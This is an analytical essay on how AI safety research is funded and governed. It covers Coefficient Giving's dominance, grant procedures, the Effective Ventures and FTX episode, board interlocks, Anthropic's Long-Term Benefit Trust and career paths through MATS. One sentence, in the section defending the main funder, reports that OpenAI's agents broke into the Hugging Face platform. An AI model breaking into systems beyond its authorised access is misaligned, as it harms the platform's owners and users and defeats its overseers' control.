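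Much of the government money also never reaches independent researchers. The largest entry is $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and does its own research. About $125 million of that was the £100 million that launched the institute, and most of the rest was for the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. In February 2026, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put that fund at £27 million, with first grants for 60 projects in eight countries, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

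OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed, so at most about a sixth of the $159 million was public money for outside researchers. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were selected, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Even if that is right, the entry overstates how much the state gives in grants.

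A government institute can still reduce the field's reliance on one donor, because it employs researchers itself. The British institute has an annual budget of about £50 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has ever given in a single year. Its researchers don't need Coefficient's approval for their salaries or their choice of project. They answer to ministers, whose priorities can change. In February 2025, for example, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. The field therefore has a second body judging which research is worth doing, but an outside laboratory can't easily turn to it when Coefficient refuses it funding.

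Berger has remarked that government institutes in Britain and the United States also struggle to retain staff. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, left to found a non-profit called Resolution with colleagues from the team that ran the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

### Attempts to spread decisions

More donors do not necessarily mean more independent decisions. Coefficient's multi-donor funds let other people add money to a programme, but its staff still choose the grants. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna described Coefficient's research as shared infrastructure that she and Dustin Moskovitz had always meant other donors to use. Donors who rely on it don't need to hire their own experts, but one mistaken assessment can misdirect money from several of them.

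For AI safety, Coefficient has usually preferred to advise donors on their own giving. In October 2025 it said that it advised more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to the field, and it invited others who planned to give at least $250,000 a year to seek its advice. These donors can reject its suggestions, so they may add some judgement of their own, though how often they do can't be told from their names alone.

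In arguing for more funders, Coefficient says that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that others could correct their blind spots. It gives the example of technical research, where it was slow to recognise that more capable AI had made safety work more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in the area. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said funding also fell short because the organisation had too few grantmakers and found it hard to hire them. He added that its searches had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

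Coefficient also estimates that grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make in the field. The estimate appears in an appeal to donors, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, it indicates how much the field loses by depending so heavily on one donor. Some of the best projects do not suit the largest donor, or need money from someone else to be credible. A conservative policy group, for instance, may persuade fellow conservatives more easily if its donors are conservative too.

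Many recipients try to keep any one funder's contribution below half of their income, which gives outside donors extra influence. If a recipient will take no more than a fraction c of its income from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere lets Good Ventures give up to c/(1 − c) dollars. That is one dollar at a limit of one half, and 25 cents at GiveWell's limit of 20 per cent. Outside donations therefore affect how large the organisation can become, instead of replacing money that the main funder would have given.

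Regranting lets more people decide where money goes, but it doesn't add new donors. A funder gives a budget to several people, called regrantors, who each choose recipients. On Manifund, a platform for such grants, regrantors make their own decisions in public and can send money within days, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. This suits small projects, whose merits a friend or colleague may see before a foundation does. But the July 2026 dataset records only $5.4 million from Manifund, less than 1 per cent of its itemised grants.

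The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate procedure, in which several recommenders divide one budget. In outline, it works like this:

1. Organisations apply, and the recommenders study and discuss the applications.
2. Each recommender estimates how valuable the next portion of money would be to each applicant. The value normally falls as the applicant receives more.
3. A computer program lets the recommenders take turns. Each turn places one portion where that recommender values it most, given what the applicants have already received.
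4. The people whose money it is can give some recommenders more weight than others, and they make the final decision.

Suppose two recommenders divide $200,000 among three applicants in portions of $50,000. No applicant can use more than two portions. The table shows how much each recommender values each applicant's first and second portions.

| Applicant | First recommender | Second recommender |
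|---|---|---|
| A | 10, then 8 | 5, then 2 |
| B | 6, then 3 | 5, then 2 |
| C | 0, then 0 | 9, then 7 |

The first recommender gives a portion to A, the second gives one to C, and both make the same choice on their next turns. A and C each receive $100,000 and B receives nothing, even though one recommender thinks C is worthless. A committee that averaged the scores would give A $100,000 and divide the rest equally between B and C. The procedure favours applicants whom one recommender strongly supports over those whom everyone quite likes.

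This is a safeguard against consensus, because an unpopular project needs only one champion. It works less well if the recommenders share blind spots. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had spent more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Recommenders who are short of time may rely on the same reputations, which would make their scores less independent than they seem.

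The Herfindahl index doesn't measure what this procedure achieves. Most of the fund's money is Tallinn's, so the index would count the fund as one source, and its value would be the same if he chose every grant himself.

### Resolution and Project Tailwind

Coefficient's recent growth has instead meant larger grants from one source. In July 2026 it promised up to $160 million to Resolution, which wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. That maximum is more than the total of about $144 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave between 2020 and 2025.

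Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Resolution hopes to attract several funders once it has results, but all its initial funding comes from Coefficient Giving.

The grant could spread some funding decisions, because its base funding includes a small budget for Resolution to pay for research elsewhere. It has also brought separate groups together. Resolution took in Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, and had close to 30 staff within a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A large team with ample computing power may progress much faster than scattered groups if its approach is right, but the field has committed an unusual amount of money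 and talent to that one approach, which could be wrong.

Coefficient now requires fewer people to approve a grant, typically just one person's active approval besides the main investigator's. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Requiring fewer approvals gives more freedom to individual grantmakers, whose choices may vary more than a committee's. It also gives colleagues fewer chances to spot errors.

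Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people to start new AI safety organisations. According to Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, the programme will use talent scouts, pay a bounty for successful referrals and hold pitch days with other groups. Founders can receive $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation. A third tier runs from $20 million to more than $200 million.

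Coefficient Giving's selection rules leave some room for disagreement. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* invites ideas that are not on Coefficient's list. But Coefficient's policy is to filter out proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, and promising founders then pitch to its own team. Someone with a new method for a problem Coefficient recognises has a good chance of a hearing, and a much better one than someone who thinks Coefficient has misunderstood the problem.

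Tailwind may create many more organisations without adding sources of money. The field would then look more diverse by number of organisations, even as its funding became more concentrated. The new groups could still disagree with one another, and a few might find new donors, but in their early years they would depend on the same funder's continued support.

### Would the field exist without its largest funder?

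Defenders of this arrangement reply that, for years, the alternative to one large funder was almost no funding. A contributor to the EA Forum thread *An update from Good Ventures* pointed out that Moskovitz had given more to the writer's favourite causes than anyone else among the 8.1 billion people alive. On this view, critics are blaming the one large donor for the lack of others.

The record of the early years supports them. The July 2026 dataset contains almost no grants before 2014, and nearly all funding until 2020 came from philanthropy, mostly Open Philanthropy. CHAI's launch depended on Open Philanthropy, which also funded MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) quotes Berger's account of MATS's first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project by students.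 Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Hazell worked at Coefficient until early 2026, so he was not a neutral judge, but a less adventurous funder could easily have passed over a student summer programme.

A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in 2022. It announced plans to give about $160 million but paid only about $19 million to named AI safety recipients before FTX collapsed. Its failure strengthens the case for a stable funder, and Good Ventures looks far safer. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in November 2025, according to Observer, and Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at another $11 billion or so. One dependable funder can be better for a laboratory than three unreliable ones, and the laboratory spends less time writing applications.

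The reply explains why Moskovitz and Tuna supplied so much of the money, but not why one organisation had to choose so many of the recipients. A single donor can divide decisions among people with different views, as Tallinn does through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures could have let several independent teams allocate part of its AI safety budget.

The best answer to that objection is that experienced grantmakers were scarce. Hazell guessed, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full-time in March 2026. He had seen good proposals at Coefficient wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. Splitting so few people into several full teams might have made those teams weak. But the scarcity resulted partly from how the field grew. Grantmakers learn by making grants, and a funder that wanted rival teams could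 have paid to train people for them.

It is harder to judge whether the main funder discouraged other donors. Donors who expect Coefficient to fund every obvious project have less reason to investigate those projects. Mowshowitz similarly warns that the clearest opportunities probably have funding already, and he advises donors to look for projects they know about personally. But Open Philanthropy's early grants paid for people and institutions that made AI safety respectable, which probably helped bring in governments and companies later. Both effects may be real, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the grants.

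The claim that nobody else would pay is also weaker than it was. Governments run their own institutes, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, though its wealth comes from a company that safety researchers need to examine. Berger has changed his defence accordingly, and now argues that philanthropy can act faster than governments and that AI companies should not regulate themselves. For example, Coefficient funds Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This is a good reason for philanthropists to fund the field, but it would apply equally well to five foundations that made their decisions separately.

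## Shared founders, boards and legal parents

Organisations with separate funders may still not make decisions independently, because the same people can help govern several of them. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Forethought Foundation were all part of one charity. Two of the charity's trustees also held posts in FTX's philanthropic arm, which helped fund the charity.

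### What counts as an interlock

An interlock is a link between two organisations that lasts only while one person helps govern both. Usually that person votes on both boards, but a chief executive who sits on another organisation's board also creates an interlock. *Interlocking Directorates*, an early review of research on company boards, calls the shared director a "human linking pin".

A shared founder is a weaker connection, because founders often give up their authority. According to Forethought's *William MacAskill*, MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can (which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity), 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The Forethought Foundation and the present Forethought, where he is a senior research fellow, bring the total to six. This history helps explain why the six share ideas, but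 it does not give him a vote in any of them.

An adviser, such as Dan Hendrycks at xAI, has access to an organisation's leaders but no vote. A shared legal parent is a stronger tie than a shared board member. If two projects belong to one charity, the same trustees can overrule both, and a lawsuit over one can cost the other money.

### Why boards share members

Sociologists have long argued about why companies share directors and whether it matters. *What Do Interlocks Do?* (Mizruchi, 1996) reviews the rival explanations and the criticisms of this research. On one account, these shared directorships, or interlocks, are a means of control. For example, a bank might want a seat on a borrower's board to protect its loan. On another, they spread information, since a director who has watched one company handle a problem can advise the next. Interlocks may also have no purpose. Boards recruit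 people their members know and trust, so boards drawn from a small social circle often choose the same people.

When a shared director leaves, the choice of replacement can help show whether the seat was used for control or the overlap came from a small social circle. An organisation that used the seat for control would want to fill it with another of its own people. If the overlap came from a small social circle, the replacement would probably come from the same circle but might link a different pair of organisations.

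Charting interlocks is much easier than showing that they change anything. *Interlocking Directorates* found weak and inconsistent evidence about their causes and effects. Decades of further work did not settle the matter, and *Networks of corporate power revisited* (2011) attributed the field's decline partly to its limited ability to answer what Mizruchi called the "So what?" question.

American law bars companies in the same line of business from sharing directors. Who Rules America's *Interlocking Directorates in the Corporate Community* traces 13 people who linked Citigroup to 25 other corporations, and because of this rule none of the 25 was a bank. The rule for charities in England and Wales is looser. A trustee can also hold a post at a funder, but the regulator, the Charity Commission, expects trustees to manage conflicts between their posts.

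### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures was the charity with the two FTX-linked trustees. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of its American arm in January 2023 and later also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, described its history in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). Effective Ventures began in 2011 as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, and grew into a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status and administrative staff to projects run by other people. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, whose separate boards worked closely together.

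By November 2022 Effective Ventures housed eleven named projects and three independent researchers. The projects included 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Forethought Foundation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the grantmaker EA Funds, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The projects' combined budget was more than $100 million.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation, was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism and changed its name to avoid confusion with its project of the same name. EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* gives the Centre for Effective Altruism as the foundation's parent. This is probably the old name for Effective Ventures, because Robinson lists the foundation and the Centre side by side as Effective Ventures projects.

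A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *CEA Disambiguation* argued that the projects were one organisation because one board made the decisions, so a complaint about the Centre for Effective Altruism was a complaint about Effective Ventures as a whole. That is right about legal responsibility, but it exaggerates how closely the trustees directed the work. Robinson writes that they spent more time on their duties than trustees of a typical non-profit, but had too many projects to oversee each one adequately. Neither charity had a chief executive before FTX collapsed, and the only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022.

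The projects could therefore disagree about research or strategy without much interference from the board. They were much less independent legally and financially, since each was exposed to the others' mistakes. As a trustee of the British charity, MacAskill for a time helped govern four of the bodies he had founded. The Global Priorities Institute was not one of the four, because it belonged to Oxford University.

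### The trustees with posts at FTX

Nick Beckstead was the other trustee with a post at FTX. He had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, which says he investigated its 2021 grant of almost $12 million to CHAI. By November 2022 he was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which had created the FTX Future Fund. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Both men were therefore trustees of an organisation that received money from a funder they also led or advised.

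The British charity reported the problem to its regulator, the Charity Commission, on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the charity then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. By 2 December the trustees had excluded their two colleagues from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December. Meanwhile the other trustees set the FTX money aside and obtained National Crime Agency clearance, which protects people from prosecution for handling money that may turn out to be criminal.

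The Commission concluded in its May 2024 report that these trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". It was more critical of how Effective Ventures had handled conflicts of interest before the collapse. The two men's posts at FTX had made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or the FTX Foundation at any given time. Effective Ventures had not required new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, and neither trustees nor staff had received formal training on the subject. But the Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the FTX money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. Both men resigned during the inquiry.

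Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing. That is accurate, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring for the period before October 2022, because a charity that does not ask its trustees to declare conflicts has few records in which an inquiry could find one.

The British charity returned $4,246,503 to the FTX bankruptcy estate. Robinson put the full settlement at $26.8 million, equal to all the money received. That total appears to cover both charities, in which case the American one repaid about $22.5 million.

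Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, Mintz, to find out whether anyone there had known about the fraud. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone had. This and related legal work cost more than $750,000. Because Effective Ventures commissioned the investigation and has not published the details, outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

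### What the overlapping posts did

If the findings are right, the trustee who ran the FTX Foundation could not give Effective Ventures the information it most needed about its funder, because he didn't have it. His presence on the board also did not make the charity cautious with FTX's money. Robinson admits that in 2022 some projects spent funds that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

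The overlap also left the board without two members in a crisis. Recusal, or leaving a decision to colleagues who have no conflict of interest, protects a board if the decision is small and rare. After November 2022, FTX affected much of what the board had to discuss. Trustees who could no longer contribute much left, and Robinson names recusal as one reason.

Sharing a legal parent did more to limit what people could say. In the first weeks after the bankruptcy, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. One person's statement could create legal costs for every project, including those whose staff did not want to discuss FTX. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. Effective Ventures relaxed the policy considerably in February 2023.

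Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits, but he thinks it seriously damaged the movement's attempts to understand what had happened. Some of the people who knew most could not speak freely. No funder had asked for their silence, and the restriction applied to all of them whatever they thought about FTX.

### New boards after the separation

In late 2023, the two Effective Ventures boards decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations. One aim was to stop a legal or financial problem in one project from spreading to the rest. All the trustees who had served before the FTX collapse had left the boards by then or soon afterwards.

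All the trustees were replaced, but the new ones came from the same network of organisations. A commenter on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, a 2023 announcement, pointed out that every director of the American charity was a current or former member of Open Philanthropy. One of them, Robinson, had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, according to Effective Ventures' *Who we are*.

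Robinson's explanation fits the idea that interlocks come from a small social circle. The boards came to value operational experience more and a background in philosophy less, but they still wanted trustees who understood effective altruism. He acknowledges that such people are more likely to have conflicts of interest, because friendships and working relationships in the movement overlap. He tried to hand over his own post at the American charity, but a long search produced no suitable successor. Few people had the right experience, and whoever took the job would face heavy criticism and have no security.

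80,000 Hours completed its separation in 2025 and named five directors for its new operating company (80,000 Hours, 2025). They were an Open Philanthropy employee, the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a manager at the UK AI Security Institute, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute and a former head of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A separate foundation handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Its three trustees were the same Centre for Effective Altruism officer, Effective Ventures' chief lawyer and the chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy.

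Since the separation, 80,000 Hours can go bankrupt, be sued or issue a statement without involving the other projects, and its directors can give it their full attention. But nearly all the directors came from organisations that already worked closely together, so the separation did less to bring in people who would question the movement's assumptions.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has taken longer to leave Effective Ventures. *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on 2025, describes it as still part of that organisation.

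### The boards of Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has two boards because most of its staff work for one of two legal entities. Cari Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs its grantmakers. The other managers on that board are Dustin Moskovitz, Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, the head of GiveWell. Tuna also chairs the board of the non-profit for research staff, where the other members include Moskovitz and Rakesh Mehta. An earlier Open Philanthropy page listed Divesh Makan in Mehta's current seat.

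The obvious reason for Tuna and Moskovitz to hold seats is control, since most of the money is theirs. They may mostly defer to staff, but they are half of the managers, so they don't have to rely on informal influence if they disagree with Berger.

Hassenfeld is one of Coefficient's four managers, and Tuna sits on GiveWell's board. Sharing information is a plausible reason for this, since the two organisations, formerly partners, still support many of the same charities. But Hassenfeld also has an interest in how much Coefficient spends on global health, which competes with AI safety for the same fortune. Leaders of AI safety recipients such as CHAI, CAIS and Forethought have no vote among the managers, though they may have friends on Coefficient's staff.

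### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A movement leader has also helped to oversee one of the largest AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its public mission. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust alone owns a special class of stock that gives it the right to elect directors.

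Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now choose four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held the seats in early October 2026. The Trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

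The empty seat could change the outcome of a vote if the Trust's directors disagreed with the other three. On a full board, the Trust's directors would have a majority of four to three. With one seat empty, the vote would be tied, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have the casting vote.

It is also hard to judge how secure the Trust's power is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* report, notes that the Trust's rules are undisclosed. loops presumes that they let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it. Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing gave its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Those matters include the election of directors, except for the majority that the Trust chooses.

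Zach Robinson was a trustee from the start, so he oversaw Anthropic while running first Effective Ventures' American charity and then the Centre for Effective Altruism. He and Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, left the trust in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, would join. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July, and Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October.

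By late October 2026 the trustees were Bernanke, Stubbs, Richard Fontaine and Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, with one seat vacant. Fontaine leads a national security think tank and Shah leads a global health charity. None of the four runs an effective altruist movement organisation. If the Centre for Effective Altruism had used Robinson's seat for control, it would probably have tried to keep it, and nothing suggests that it tried to. It looks more like people who knew Robinson or his work chose him because they trusted him.

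The Trust's independence from Anthropic is now a more pressing question than its ties to effective altruism. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, the company they oversee. Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees cannot own shares in Anthropic, but the prospect of a job there could still influence them.

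### How to read the links

The table below matches people to organisations so that readers can count interlocks. G means that a person governs the organisation as a board member, trustee or chief executive, A means that they advise it, and E means that they work for it without governing it. The date matters because two posts make an interlock only if one person holds them at the same time.

| Person | Date | Effective Ventures | FTX Foundation | 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | Anthropic's Trust |
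|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | November 2022 | G | G | | | | |
| William MacAskill | November 2022 | G | A | | | | |
| Zach Robinson | 2024 | G | | | | | G |
| Anna Weldon | 2025 | E | | G | | | |
| Alex Lawsen | 2025 | | | G | E | | |
| Cari Tuna | 2026 | | | | G | G | |
| Elie Hassenfeld | 2026 | | | | G | G | |

To find the number of interlocks between two organisations, give each person a 1 for every G and a 0 for anything else. Then multiply each person's two values and add up the results:

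L = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

Here x and y are a person's values for the first and second organisations. For Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, Tuna and Hassenfeld each contribute 1 × 1, so L is 2. Sociologists call this a double interlock. It is less likely than a single interlock to end by chance, because both people would have to leave.

For Effective Ventures and the FTX Foundation, L is only 1, because Beckstead contributes 1 and MacAskill contributes 1 × 0 = 0. The Charity Commission was concerned about both men, so a strict count can miss a relationship that matters. It also shows no interlock between 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, even though Lawsen worked for one and helped govern the other.

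Counting longer chains creates the opposite problem, because it can suggest influence that the dates rule out. In the table, Beckstead links the FTX Foundation to Effective Ventures, and Robinson links Effective Ventures to Anthropic's Trust. But Robinson joined Effective Ventures two months after FTX went bankrupt, and the Trust did not exist until 2023.

The table has no columns for CHAI or CAIS because none of these people is known to have governed either. Open Philanthropy provided most of CAIS's income in 2023, and could have cut off that funding without a seat on its board.

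## Career paths between research centres, funders and movement bodies

Far more people in AI safety change jobs than sit on boards. At least ten of Forethought's fourteen staff in November 2026 had previously held a post at another research centre, funder or movement organisation in the same network. Its director had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one of its research fellows had been a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they matter more for independence when one employer has power over the other, because a grantmaker who hopes to work for a recipient may judge it too kindly.

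### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these figures, the technical workforce doubled in three years. The apparent fivefold rise in non-technical work is harder to believe, because the 2022 count may have missed people and one reader replied that governance seemed to be growing more slowly than technical research.

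The total of 1,100 is probably also too low. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it left out dozens of organisations that do at least some AI safety work, and the author agreed to add several. The analysis estimates that technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have gone from 1,100 people to about 1,300 by September 2026. Another commenter said that OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025.

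Julian Hazell guesses that 30 to 60 people investigate AI safety grants full-time, which implies roughly one grantmaker for every 20 to 40 people in the field. A funder that wants to hire someone who understands the work therefore has to recruit largely from organisations it funds.

### From student group to first job

Many careers in the field start at university. Tom Barnes joined the effective altruism group at Warwick as a student, graduated in July 2021 and interned at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. By September he was a junior researcher at an organisation that directs donations, according to Founders Pledge's *Tom Barnes*.

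The Centre for Effective Altruism supports student groups and hires from them. Cian Mullarkey ran groups at Trinity College Dublin and New York University, and worked for CHAI's partner BERI, before joining the Centre. Jessica McCurdy led the group at Yale and later became the Centre's director of community growth, according to the Centre's *Jessica McCurdy*. She now works at Forethought.

McCurdy has argued that running a student group is one of the most useful things a student can do. A former co-organiser had sent her a list of 15 people from their group who had graduated in the previous five years and now worked on catastrophic risks. She thought some of them might be among the ten people concerned with those risks who had the most influence on American AI policy. Her evidence comes from one group, which she helped to run, and a list of successes leaves out the members who lost interest.

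Survey data give broader support, though again reported by someone whose job was to promote the groups. McCurdy wrote in *Rekindling the Fire* that people named university groups more often than any other community-building effort. She drew on a 2022 survey of the movement and an unreleased survey by Open Philanthropy.

A student who wants to make a career of this interest can then go to 80,000 Hours, which publishes career guides, advises people individually and runs a job board. The board saves newcomers a lot of searching, but it also gives its editors some influence over the field, since a newcomer who can't tell a serious laboratory from a weak one may treat a listing as a recommendation. Some of the staff have worked for such employers themselves. Eirin Evjen, for instance, was chief of staff to MacAskill at the Forethought Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*.

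Career advice rarely leads straight to a permanent research post. Most employers want evidence that someone can do the work, and internships and fellowships provide it. CHAI takes interns, and the CAIS philosophy fellowship brought in people trained in philosophy. John Bridge worked as a constitutional and international lawyer for the British government before taking the Centre for the Governance of AI's winter fellowship. He then became a researcher at Forethought, according to Forethought's *John Bridge*.

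### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is the largest of these programmes for which detailed figures exist. Fellows spend 12 weeks doing research under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute. The summer 2026 cohort received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing and meals. Fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, according to MATS.

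About 2,200 people applied for that cohort and about 120 received offers, or one in eighteen. An internal analysis by MATS describes how it chose them. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and then language models scored the rest. On the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, the score was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

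MATS also multiplied the research-skills mark by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the subject directly, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants each earned 80 on every part, the one with directly relevant experience would score 80 overall. The one from a distant field would have a research mark of 48 and score 64 overall. About 600 applicants with the highest scores went on to the last stage, in which mentors ranked those who had applied to work with them.

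This multiplier is a sensible way to find people who can be useful within 12 weeks. It also favours applicants with related experience, many of whom will have completed earlier courses and fellowships. MATS scores experience, not opinions, so the formula does not directly reward agreement with a mentor, though a mentor's own ranking could.

### Where the fellows go

By early 2026, 446 people had been through MATS. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* states that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Both figures cover only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to a MATS recruitment notice. If 80 per cent of all 446 stayed in the field, they would number about 360, nearly a third of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate of the field. The true share is probably lower, since that estimate missed some people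 and recent fellows may not have found jobs yet.

Outcomes were less impressive for one group of fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. Within five months of finishing, 61 per cent worked full-time on AI safety. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for doctorates and 17 per cent had no job. Only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, which is probably one person, since the percentages fit a group of about 18. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but the retrospective found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

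These results are compatible with the 80 per cent figure, which MATS measured after people had had longer to find work. They suggest that the first year can be uncertain. Someone with no salary and a grant application pending has more reason to care what funders think than someone with a permanent post.

Some MATS alumni also help build the systems that the field worries about. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 report based on 72 replies, records two who described their work as pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also mentioned alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model and gives the model most of its abilities. Whether such a job counts as AI safety depends on whether Anthropic's progress makes AI safer overall, which people in the field disagree about.

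In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 people replied. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. Alumni also mentioned a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Together, these three answers about reputation and contacts had 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. This bias probably inflates the survey's employment figures more than it distorts the comparison between skills and contacts.

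A programme of this kind can also draw mentors from its former participants. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, went through MATS and now mentors there. In the recruitment post *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Tom Davidson of Forethought also takes fellows, according to MATS. A new researcher may therefore get a first project, reference and job from people who entered the field by the same route a few years earlier.

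### Moves later in a career

After a few years of research, people tend to move into grantmaking, start an organisation, or join a company or government, and many do more than one of these. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists earlier posts as a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Davidson helped found Forethought in mid-2024, when the UK institute was less than a year old, so he probably worked there between Open Philanthropy and Forethought.

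Two other people moved from funders to Forethought. Hazel Browne was a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient before she joined, according to Forethought's *Hazel Browne*. Fin Moorhouse had worked at Longview Philanthropy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*. By November 2026 he no longer appeared on Forethought's staff list. Max Dalton came to Forethought from a movement body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he had been executive director, according to Forethought's *Max Dalton*.

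Adam Gleave was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2022, while he was a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, CHAI's university. He finished his doctorate in 2022 and then ran FAR.AI, which he co-founded, according to his profile on Manifund. A doctoral student would seldom help to decide which researchers receive grants in a larger field, but in this one a student could know the work as well as almost anyone available.

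Companies also recruit from the non-profits. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI before becoming a safety researcher at Anthropic, according to the same site. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, also joined Anthropic. Toby Shevlane describes in *Toby Shevlane* working part-time at the Centre for the Governance of AI during his doctorate and then joining Google DeepMind's strategy and governance team. Some people move from companies to non-profits. Tamera Lanham left Anthropic's alignment team and became a visiting scholar at Forethought, according to Forethought's *Tamera Lanham*.

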